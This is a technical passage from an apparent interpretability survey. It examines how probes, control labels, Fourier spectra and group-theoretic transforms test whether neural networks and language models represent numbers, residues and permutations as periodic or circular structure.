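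Held-out residues can also fail when the circle is real, if there are too few training residues for the number of dimensions. Suppose the activations contain an exact circle, but each residue also has its own random vector, spread over a very large number of dimensions. The probe can then fit the training residues with a mixture of the circle and those random vectors, and only the part that uses the circle carries over to a new residue. These are the expected scores when the tester leaves out one residue at a time and uses the smallest weights that fit the rest exactly:

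| Residues | No circle | Circle has 1% of the variance | Circle has 10% of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | −0.36 | −0.30 | 0.14 |
| 12 | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.50 |
| 24 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 113 | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The training R² is 1 in every cell. A low held-out score for weekdays or months is compatible with a perfect circle that accounts for a modest share of the variance, and the no-circle column is a better baseline for that score than zero. In the 10% column, the predicted points have roughly the right angles but lie too close to the centre, which lowers R², so the angles are worth checking too.

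Reducing the activations to a few principal components can help, provided those components contain the circle. In this idealised case, the first two are the cosine and sine. Five components are a poor choice for weekdays, because leaving out one day gives six training points, which a probe with five weights and a constant fits exactly, with no extra points to average out the noise. Another way to avoid the problem is to train the probe on a task with many more values, as Feucht and colleagues did with addition.

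### Control labels

Control labels are random labels used to measure how well a probe fits when there is no structure to find. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea in a study of how the language model ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same probes on the real and the random tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

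| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good if we compare only their accuracy on real tags, but even the linear probe could memorise most of the random tags.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which makes memorising easier. The same could happen with residues, so a layer with a higher R² doesn't necessarily have a clearer circle.

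To apply the method to a circle, the tester shuffles the angles among the residues, so that all prompts with the same residue still share an angle, and refits the probe with the same settings. Shuffling the angles separately for each prompt would make the control far too weak. With 39,601 prompts and 4,096 columns, the control probe would score only about 0.10 on its training data, and a probe on a model that had only memorised a table of sums would easily score higher.

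A probe may rely on a variable related to the one being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could predict success partly from position. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the within-position shuffle. Similarly, to check whether a probe for the sum relies on operand a, a tester can shuffle the sums among prompts with the same a.

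Control labels are still a standard check in 2026, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation and is unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random tag. This objection matters less for residues, because each residue has only one angle.

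The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. If the activations identify each word, they already contain what the control task needs. Similarly, a high score on shuffled angles shows that the activations distinguish the residues. This makes the score on the real angles uninformative, but it is not evidence against a circle.

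### An untrained network

Running the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights rules out scores that come from the input format or the architecture. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, can produce such scores. Mistral 7B's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so the last token of 375 is 5. Even with random weights, the activations at that token would depend strongly on the digit, and a linear probe can easily fit ten digits using thousands of columns. A probe for period 10 would score close to 1, even on numbers it had never seen. Only holding out whole digits or testing an untrained copy would show that the model hadn't learned this circle.

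In a small modular network, a probe for the sum that uses all the pairs scores close to zero before training, as the calculation for 512 random neurons showed. A high score after training must therefore come from something the network learned, but the network could have learned an arbitrary vector for each sum.

### Neighbouring periods

If a probe succeeds only because it has many dimensions, it should do about equally well at every period. The tester can check this by including periods that the model has no reason to use. Fu and colleagues did this for the numbers 0 to 999 with ten-fold cross-validation, training classifiers on nine tenths of the numbers and testing them on the rest, in rotation, until every number had been tested. They report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100%. Classifiers using their transformer's embeddings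 scored 96% for residues modulo 2, 64% modulo 5 and 85% modulo 10, but close to 0 modulo 3, 7 and 9.

The comparison periods should share no factor with the suspected ones. The embeddings also had a kappa of 35% modulo 4, which Fu and colleagues call nontrivial, but nearly all of that could come from parity. A classifier that could only distinguish odd numbers from even ones could narrow the residue modulo 4 to two options and guess right half the time, for a kappa of 33%. Sine-cosine regression doesn't have this problem, because waves with periods 2 and 4 are uncorrelated over a whole number of cycles.

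A smooth number line can make a sweep over periods look selective, because it gives higher scores at long periods than at short ones. A peak at period 10 with low scores at 9 and 11 is good evidence against a number line, but high scores at every period above 80 are not.

### Input embeddings

A circle found in a late layer may already have been present in the input embeddings. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so information from the embeddings can pass through many layers unchanged. Štefánik and colleagues found that a probe trained on one layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters also worked on most other layers, except the first and last. They attribute this mainly to the residual stream. Fitting the same probe to the input embeddings shows how much of a later layer's score the embeddings already account for.

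This control matters most for operands, whose tokens already identify them. In a prompt such as "a+b=", the final token is the same every time, so its input embedding can't contain information about the sum, and any wave in the sum at that position must come from later layers.

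## From a periodic signal to a recoverable residue

A probe can reach R² = 0.99 on both the cosine and the sine and still give the wrong residue most of the time. Residues are whole numbers, so the predicted angle has to be converted to one of them, and the result is correct only if the angle is closer to the true residue's position than to any other residue's.

### R² and the number of residues

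Neighbouring residues are 2π/n radians apart on the circle, so the readout is correct when the angular error is less than π/n. The cosine and sine each have a variance of 0.5. At R² = 0.99 the mean squared error is therefore 0.005, and its square root, the typical error, is 0.071. On a circle of radius 1, an error of this size turns the predicted point by about 0.071 radians, or 4°.

If the errors are Gaussian, the readout almost never fails with ten residues, because the limit of 0.314 radians is more than four standard deviations away. With 113 residues, the limit drops to 0.028 radians, and the error stays below it only 31% of the time.

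| Modulus n | Accuracy at R² = 0.99 | Accuracy at R² = 0.999 | R² needed for 99% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0.970 |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 0.979 |
| 24 | 94% | 100% | 0.995 |
| 59 | 55% | 98% | 0.9991 |
| 113 | 31% | 79% | 0.9998 |

As a rule of thumb, 99% accuracy requires 1 − R² to be no more than about 3/n².

R² is a much weaker guide to accuracy when the errors aren't Gaussian. A probe for 113 residues that is exact on 199 prompts out of 200 and returns a random angle on the last one has R² = 0.99 and an accuracy above 99%. A probe that misses every prompt by just over half a step has R² = 0.9992 and an accuracy of zero. Counting the correct residues is safer than inferring the number from R².

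Digits are an easy case because there are only ten of them. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems and read the first digit of its answer from the activations at the equals sign. A two-dimensional circular probe was right about 92% of the time in the last layers. Under the Gaussian assumption, an R² of 0.94 would be enough for that accuracy. Logistic regression with ten outputs and a small neural network did no better, and a straight-line probe did badly.

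The tie shows that two dimensions are enough to read the digit, and Sun and colleagues take it as support for a circular encoding. But the sums lay between 200 and 999, so only eight first digits were possible, and all eight appeared in training. A linear map can place eight well-separated clusters on a circle in any order, so the tie can't establish that the model had already arranged them on a circle.

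### Several circles together

The modulus-113 network gets nearly every sum right, although its waves in a + b reach an R² of only 0.93 to 0.98 along the directions its output weights use. If the remaining variance were Gaussian noise, decoding from the circle at k = 14 alone would give the right residue about 12% of the time, and decoding from the one at k = 52 alone about 21%.

The circles succeed together because residues that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another. Suppose a readout scores each candidate c by adding up cos(2πk(r − c)/113) over the network's five frequencies. The correct residue scores 5. Checking all the others shows that the closest rival is 16 steps away, with a score of 2.59:

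| Frequency k | Score of a candidate 16 steps away |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 0.94 |
| 52 | −0.65 |

With only one frequency, the correct residue scores 1 and the closest incorrect residue scores 0.998. Using five frequencies widens this gap, which makes the readout far more tolerant of noise. If the errors on the five circles are independent, an R² of 0.8 on each is enough to identify more than 99% of the residues.

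The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves a bound for m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every rival by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 10% lead with 99% probability, this bound gives 8 frequencies at n = 113 and only 11 at n = 10,000. It is conservative, since the five frequencies in the trained network give a lead of 48%. The paper also reports that logarithmic curves closely fit the number of frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of moduli.

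Language models combine waves in much the same way. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260 and took a Fourier transform of its output scores across the candidate answers. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 520 raises the scores of all the numbers around 108. It barely separates 108 from 109, because it falls by less than 0.01% one step away from its peak. A wave with period 2 falls from its maximum to its minimum in one step, but it raises the scores of all even numbers equally. The sum of the five strongest waves peaked at 108.

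Levy and Geva use a similar argument to explain why a model might store digits separately. A 1% error can turn 120 into 121 if the model stores the number as a single quantity, but a 1% error in each separately stored digit is too small to change any of them.

A probe that uses many frequencies can identify whole numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for 0 to 999 from a fixed set of sine and cosine waves and applied it to the input embeddings of several language models in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They used 20-fold cross-validation to test each number with a probe that had not been trained on it. Accuracy was close to perfect for most models. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misclassified only 0, 4, 977 and 999. It scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so its success depended on the numbers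 being in the right order.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The probe did poorly on its embeddings, which showed little wave structure, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Evidently, a model can add well even if this probe can't read its embeddings.

The same approach can work with very few values. Štefánik and colleagues left out one weekday or month at a time and fitted their sinusoidal probe to the rest. In all six models, the probe correctly predicted 6 of the 7 weekdays and 11 of the 12 months when they were left out. These are the best results for each model, which favours the probe. The one miss was always the first item in the list, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, the miss became Sunday or December, so they suspect that the probe handles the value zero poorly.

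### Frequencies that share a factor with the modulus

If k and n share a factor, some residues land on exactly the same point, and no reduction in noise can separate them. A wave of frequency k has n/gcd(k, n) distinct positions, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. It therefore fixes the residue only modulo that number. For the 12-hour clock:

| Frequency k | gcd(k, 12) | Distinct positions | What the circle gives |
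| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 5 | 1 | 12 | The hour |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | The hour modulo 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | The hour modulo 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | The hour modulo 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | Odd or even |

At k = 4, hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 map to the same point on the circle. A probe for the cosine and sine at this frequency can reach R² = 1, but a readout that uses only this circle can't distinguish the four hours and will be right a quarter of the time.

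Adding k = 3 solves the problem. If the hour leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders for divisors with no common factor determine the remainder for their product. Combining k = 3 with k = 6 would not help, because the hour modulo 4 already determines whether the hour is odd or even.

Two coarse circles can identify the hour more reliably than one fine circle. At R² = 0.9, with Gaussian errors, the circle at k = 1 gives the right hour about three quarters of the time. The circles at k = 3 and k = 4 together give the right hour more than 99% of the time, because their points are 90° and 120° apart instead of 30°.

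A prime modulus rules out exact overlaps but not near ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares frequency 11 at moduli 66 and 67. At 66, the residues fall on six positions, with eleven at each. At 67, every residue has its own position, but residues 6 steps apart are separated by only 5.4°. The paper calls such groups of nearby residues approximate cosets and proposes that trained networks find the answer by intersecting several of them, as the Chinese remainder theorem does with exact groups.

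Decimal periods similarly leave ordinary numbers ambiguous. The periods that Feucht and colleagues recovered in Llama-3.1-8B (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so together they determine a sum only modulo 100 and can't distinguish 108 from 208. The model also needs a rough estimate of the sum's size, which can be off by up to 50 without changing the answer.

Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models. For residues modulo 10, Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance, was above 99% in every model. For residues modulo 7, the classifiers were close to chance in seven models, including Llama-3.2-1B, but reached a kappa of 84% in DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model.

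A linear readout of the residue modulo 7 needs a pattern in the embeddings that repeats every 7 numbers. The result for Llama-3.2-1B is therefore consistent with Kadlčík and colleagues' probe identifying nearly every number from the model's embeddings, because computing a number's remainder modulo 7 is a further, nonlinear step.

### Scatter within a class

In a small modular network, each residue has one embedding, but a language model has a separate embedding for each of the hundred numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7. A strong wave doesn't guarantee that these embeddings are similar. Fu and colleagues analyse this case using two kinds of scatter.

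Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for N numbers in all, and let T be a period that divides N. The numbers with residue r modulo T form a class whose embeddings have mean μᵣ, and μ is the mean of all N embeddings.

- The between-class scatter S_B is the average of (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ over the T classes. It measures how far apart the class means are.
- The within-class scatter S_W is the average of (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ over all N numbers, where r is the residue of n. It measures how much numbers with the same residue differ.

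Each is a matrix with one row and one column per embedding dimension, and its diagonal adds up to a total variance.

Averaging the embeddings within each class leaves only the part that repeats every T numbers. In the Fourier transform, this part consists of the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T, which are the harmonics of period T. If Φ_T is the total power at these frequencies, then

total between-class variance = Φ_T/N.

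The power at the remaining nonzero frequencies gives the total within-class variance in the same way. A spectrum therefore gives the sizes of the between-class and within-class scatter, but not their directions.

Their theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n modulo T above chance.
2. For any period T, however large Φ_T is, there are embeddings with at least that much power on which no linear classifier beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

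In short, power at the harmonics is necessary for linear recovery but not sufficient.

The claim that a nonzero Φ_T is necessary is slightly too strong. Take T = 2 and eight numbers with one-dimensional embeddings: −1, −1, −1 and 3 for the even numbers, and 1, 1, 1 and −3 for the odd ones. Both classes have mean zero, so Φ₂ = 0, but the rule "negative means even" gets six of the eight right. The proof uses only the equality of the class means, which doesn't rule out such a boundary. Still, the usual ways of fitting a probe fail when the means are equal. Least squares gives R² = 0, and logistic regression gives every class the same probability.

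To prove that power isn't sufficient, Fu and colleagues write each number as n = r + mT, where m counts the complete blocks of T numbers below it, and use the one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The class means differ only through A, because every class contains the same values of m. This gives a between-class variance of A²(T² − 1)/12, whatever the value of B. Increasing B spreads out each class without changing Φ_T. Here are two cases for the numbers 0 to 999, with T = 10 and A = 1:

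| | B = 0.01 | B = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between-class variance | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Within-class variance | 0.083 | 83,325 |
| Power Φ₁₀ | 8,250 | 8,250 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | At most 10.9% |

With B = 0.01, numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 0.99, those ending in 1 lie between 1 and 1.99, and so on, so nine cuts separate the classes perfectly. With B = 10, the embedding is r + 10m, which is n itself, and the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier with ten outputs can cut a line into at most ten intervals, each with one label. Within an interval, every complete run of ten numbers contains exactly one correct answer. Incomplete runs can raise the total to at most nine above one in ten, so accuracy over the 1,000 numbers can't exceed 10.9%.

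When B = 10, the example is a plain number line, which has plenty of power at period 10 but no peak there, since its spectrum falls smoothly. The power at a harmonic is about (AT/B)² times the power at neighbouring frequencies. The proof requires B to be larger than (T − 1)A, which for T = 10 keeps this ratio below 1.24. The example is therefore limited, because the proof concerns the amount of power, whereas researchers look for peaks. The paper's illustration uses A = 5 and B = 31, just outside the range of the proof, where the ratio is 2.6 and the classes are still thoroughly mixed.

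Ordinary noise gives a much clearer example of a high peak with no usable residue. If each number from 0 to 999 has two columns, cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10), and independent noise with standard deviation 5 is added to both, the peak at period 10 is about 11 times as high as the background. But the noise is five times the circle's radius, so a readout gets only about 13% of last digits right, compared with 10% by guessing. The Fourier transform combines all thousand numbers, so it can detect a wave far too weak to classify any one of them reliably.

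Separability depends on whether there is some direction in which the class means differ by more than the members of each class do. The largest such ratio is the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B, a quantity from Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. Fu and colleagues prove that it lies between

Φ_T / (N(T − 1)λ_max) and Φ_T / (Nλ_min),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S_W. If the within-class scatter is very uneven across directions, these limits are far apart and Φ_T says little about separability. Unevenness does no harm by itself, though, because a probe can ignore a noisy direction that doesn't contain the wave, or cancel noise that several columns share.

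### Peaks from token frequencies

Fu and colleagues then looked for the same mismatch in trained models. They trained several architectures, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The tokeniser gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. They also included a baseline without a model, which uses how often each number occurs in the text as its "embedding".

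| Source of the embeddings | Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 | Kappa modulo 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Yes | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | Yes | 78% |
| LSTM | Yes, with more power at period 10 than the transformer | About 0 |
| Token frequencies | Yes | About 0 |

For the transformer, a kappa of 85% means the classifier gets about 87% of last digits right. The LSTM's best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

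The last row gives an ordinary explanation for the peaks. How often a number occurs in text is periodic, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. Any model whose embeddings reflect how common a token is will therefore have peaks at decimal periods, even if it has learned nothing about last digits. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the token frequencies.

To find out which information in the text makes the residues separable, the researchers altered the training data and retrained the transformer.

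| Training data | Kappa modulo 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Original text | 85% |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most 2 numbers visible to one another | 53% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 52% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40% |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence of numbers from other documents | 29% |
| Every number redrawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies | About 0 |

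The Fourier spectra were nearly identical in all nine cases. In the last one, the text around a number contained no information about it, so the peaks could only have come from the token frequencies. Token frequencies were not enough to make the residues separable, but the words around a number and the other numbers nearby both helped. Even a context of two tokens made the residues more separable than pairing the text with the wrong numbers did.

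The gap between the transformer and the LSTM has more than one cause. The models that scored 85% and 78% were trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, while the LSTM was trained with the older AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer reached 72% and Gated DeltaNet 70%. The LSTM also lacked residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Adding them raised its kappa to 39% modulo 10 and 85% modulo 2. Recurrence therefore does not prevent a network from learning separable residues, as Gated DeltaNet's result also suggests.

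### Peaks from the task

Training on arithmetic can produce both peaks and separable residues without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, with operands of up to nine digits. The tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so each token of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) modulo 1,000,

where a and b are the matching groups in the two operands. Ordinary addition thus becomes a series of modular additions. With either optimiser, the embeddings developed sharp peaks, and kappa was nearly perfect modulo 2, 5 and 10.

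When the operands and the sum all fit in one token, the sum never wraps around, so the training examples would be the same if the task were addition modulo 1,111. In this setting, the peaks varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and kappa stayed near chance. One model trained with AdamW still learned to add pairs it had not seen, so separable decimal residues aren't necessary for adding small numbers.

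Nine-digit sums differ from three-digit sums in length as well as tokenisation, but another experiment compared two tokenisers on six-digit addition alone. The peaks and the separable residues appeared with a tokeniser that used three-digit groups, and neither appeared with one that gave most six-digit numbers a single token.

Which residues the model learns also depends on the base. In base 15, it learned residues modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, it learned none, not even modulo 2. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning residues modulo smaller numbers only when the base splits into coprime factors, as 15 = 3 × 5 does and 16 does not. That fits the three bases they tried, but three are too few to establish a rule.

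### How far the criticism reaches

Fu and colleagues argue that several earlier studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra alone. The new results show that this inference is unreliable. The criticism of Zhou and colleagues is partly self-criticism, since all four of them also worked on the new paper.

The objection is weak for the modulus-113 network. Its embedding table has one vector per residue, so there is no variation within a class to obscure a periodic signal. The network's representations of a sum do vary, because 113 different input pairs share each sum modulo 113. But the network's output weights are a linear classifier with one output per residue, and it is right nearly every time. Nanda and colleagues also had causal evidence from deleting frequencies in the output.

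Zhou and colleagues had causal evidence as well, for their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. They removed either the fast or the slow waves from what each layer contributes to the output scores, and measured accuracy on held-out sums:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From the neuron layers only | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 99.7% |
| Fast (periods of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |
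| Slow (longer periods) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |

The errors also matched the explanation. Without the fast waves in attention, answers were off by less than 6. Without the slow waves in the neuron layers, the last digit was still right but the answer was off by 10, 50 or 100.

In a second experiment, the smaller GPT-2 was trained on addition from scratch and got 54% of test sums right. With frozen embeddings from the pretrained model, it got 100% in all five runs. The pretrained embeddings therefore help, but they contain much more than periodic waves, so the experiment can't establish that the waves were responsible.

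The criticism is fairer for the other models in that paper. The evidence for GPT-J and Phi-2 consists of spectra and error patterns. The researchers could not inspect the activations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, so the only evidence for those models is that most errors were multiples of 10. The newer probes still support the older conclusion about GPT-2-XL's embeddings, with a kappa of 99.4% modulo 10.

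Fu and colleagues also tested whether separable residues help a model learn arithmetic. They took two of their transformers, one pretrained on the original text and the other on text with randomly redrawn numbers, and fine-tuned both on six-digit and nine-digit addition. Both had the peaks, but only the first had separable residues, and it learned faster on both tasks. It had also learned whatever else ordinary text teaches about numbers, so the comparison doesn't show that the residues were the cause.

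## Periodic structure that a plain DFT misses

A flat or messy spectrum does not rule out a circular representation, because a DFT detects only patterns that are periodic in the order in which the tester lists the inputs. Multiplying every residue by a constant, as described earlier, gives only a small family of orders, and some tasks need an order outside it. In other tasks, the activations are just as regular but do not form a single circle.

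### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. Because they include every nonzero residue, 3 is a generator, and the exponent that produces a residue is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying residues adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, 4 has exponent 4 and 5 has exponent 5. Their sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7, the same as 4 × 5 = 20. A network can therefore multiply nonzero residues by adding angles on a circle with six positions, ordered by exponent. Residue 0 is not a power of 3, so it has no position on the circle.

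Suppose neuron C carries the cosine of 2π·log(a)/6 and neuron S carries the sine, and both output zero for a = 0.

| Residue a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent | none | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Neuron S | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

A DFT over a in the usual order gives these powers, folded with their mirror images:

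| Frequency | Neuron C | Neuron S | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1 | 11.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 0.2 | 14 |

The pooled spectrum is exactly flat. Neuron C has 66% of its power at frequency 3, but random noise over seven values has, on average, 61% of its power at its strongest frequency. If we drop residue 0 and order the remaining residues by exponent, neuron C's values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and both neurons have all their power at frequency 1.

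The same thing happens for every prime p. Write χ(a) for the point at angle 2πj·log(a)/(p − 1) on the unit circle in the complex plane, with χ(0) = 0 and j not a multiple of p − 1. Its plain DFT at frequency k is a Gauss sum:

G(k) = Σ χ(a) · e^(−2πika/p), summed over a from 0 to p − 1.

Substituting b = ka turns this into G(1)/χ(k). Since χ(k) has absolute value 1, every nonzero frequency has the same power. The power at frequency 0 is zero, and the total is p(p − 1) by Parseval's theorem, so each of the p − 1 nonzero frequencies has power p.

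The plain spectrum of a single neuron that follows a perfect multiplicative wave isn't perfectly flat, but no frequency can hold more than 4/(p − 1) of its power. At p = 113 that limit is 3.6%, while the strongest frequency in random noise averages 8%, so the wave's spectrum is flatter than that of noise.

A probe with plain angles fails in the same way. Fitted to neurons C and S over all seven residues, it scores R² = 0 for the cosine and 0.67 for the sine, whichever frequency the tester chooses. The average, 0.33, is exactly what two columns of noise would be expected to score. With angles taken from the exponents, the probe scores 1 on both targets over the six nonzero residues. (The comparison is useful only if the layer has far fewer columns than there are residues.)

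### Flat spectra in trained networks

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) drew the wrong conclusion from such a spectrum in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. For addition, the embedding's spectrum had a few sharp peaks. For multiplication, they reported that the network uses all frequencies equally, with larger cosine than sine components, and they took this to be a different kind of representation.

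*The Discrete-Log Clock* reordered the embedding by exponent. Its network has the same architecture as the modulus-113 addition network, but it multiplies nonzero residues.

| Measurement | Usual order | Exponent order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum (0 if all frequencies are equal, near 1 if one dominates) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies above five times the median | 0 | 4 |
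| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56, out of 56 possible ones on a circle of 112 exponents. Because 2, 8 and 56 share a factor with 112, their waves can't distinguish some residues. For example, the exponents of c and 113 − c always differ by 56, and all three waves complete whole turns over 56 steps. If the network used only these four frequencies, it could distinguish an answer c from its negative, 113 − c, only by the wave at 47.

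Exponents may also explain the cosine bias. A multiplicative wave with an even frequency has the same value at a and −a, so its plain DFT contains only cosines, while one with an odd frequency gives only sines. A network with more power at even exponent frequencies would therefore show the cosine bias that Furuta and colleagues described. This explanation is a guess because they didn't publish a spectrum in exponent order, but three of the four frequencies in *The Discrete-Log Clock* are even.

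Furuta and colleagues froze parts of a network trained on one operation and reused them to learn another. Embeddings from addition hindered learning multiplication, and vice versa. But when they reused everything except the embedding and output weights, training on either operation sped up learning the other. This hints at a shared algorithm, since we would expect the same results if both networks add angles and differ only in which residue gets which angle.

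Reordering by exponent was already in use before 2026. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) wrote down weights for multiplication as cosines of the discrete logarithm, treated 0 separately, and reordered its trained network's weights by exponent before transforming them, although *The Discrete-Log Clock* counts it among the papers that used the plain DFT. In a two-layer network with modulus 97, the weights became steadily more concentrated on single frequencies during training.

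The same paper gives a way to work out the order in advance. It conjectures that standard networks learn a two-operand task modulo p if the answer has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)). The natural order then sorts a by g₁(a), b by g₂(b) and, if h is invertible, each answer c by h⁻¹(c). For multiplication, g₁ and g₂ are discrete logarithms, and h raises the generator to the power of its input.

For a² + b², the operands are ordered by their squares and the answers stay in the usual order. A wave in a² also has a flat spectrum under a plain DFT, by a similar Gauss sum, and it contains only cosines because a and −a have the same square. This is consistent with the results of Furuta and colleagues, who found a cosine-biased embedding for this task and a few sharp peaks in the output weights.

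### Permutations have no single circle

Reordering cannot help when the order of the operands matters. Turning a circle by 30° and then by 60° gives the same result in either order, but swapping objects 1 and 2 and then objects 2 and 3 gives a different result if the swaps are reversed. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, which means they can be combined and undone. If we give each permutation an angle so that composing permutations adds their angles, then either every angle is 0°, or even permutations get 0° and odd ones get 180°.

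Matrices replace the angles in a representation, which assigns each element a matrix so that composing elements multiplies their matrices. An irreducible representation cannot be split into smaller ones. For residues, the irreducible representations use rotation matrices, whose entries are cosines and sines. For permutations of three objects, one irreducible representation rotates and reflects an equilateral triangle. The corresponding "standard" representation for five objects uses 4 × 4 matrices to permute five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

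*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) defines the group Fourier transform as the change of basis that splits a group's action into its irreducible representations. It compares two groups with six elements, the residues modulo 6 and the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. The same six activations have different spectra under the two groups, so the tester needs to know which group the task uses.

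The power share is still an R², but it now comes from regressing a neuron's values on all the entries of a representation's matrices. A representation with d × d matrices supplies d² columns, so larger representations have a higher noise baseline. In S₅, the baseline is 1/119 of the variance, or 0.8%, for the even-odd representation, 13% for the standard one and 30% for the largest, which has 6 × 6 matrices.

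In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) applied this transform to a one-hidden-layer network trained on S₅. The embeddings and output weights lay almost entirely in two representations, the even-odd and the standard, so their rank was 17 out of a possible 120. The researchers proposed that the network multiplies the matrices of a and b and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the matrix for abc⁻¹, which peaks when c = ab. For residues, this trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the score in the modulus-113 network. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and using only that part lowered the test loss by 70%.

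In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. They found that each side of a neuron's pre-activation took only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole coset. A coset is a subgroup shifted by one element, such as all permutations that put object 4 first. In their account, one side depends on which coset contains the first permutation, and the other on which coset contains the second. The two values cancel exactly when the product puts a particular object in a particular place. Enough such neurons together identify the product without multiplying any matrices.

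The group transform cannot settle this dispute, because a function that is constant on cosets also has its power in one or a few representations, and the number of cosets that ab and c share rises and falls with the trace. Stander and colleagues argue that their account explains more, including why replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

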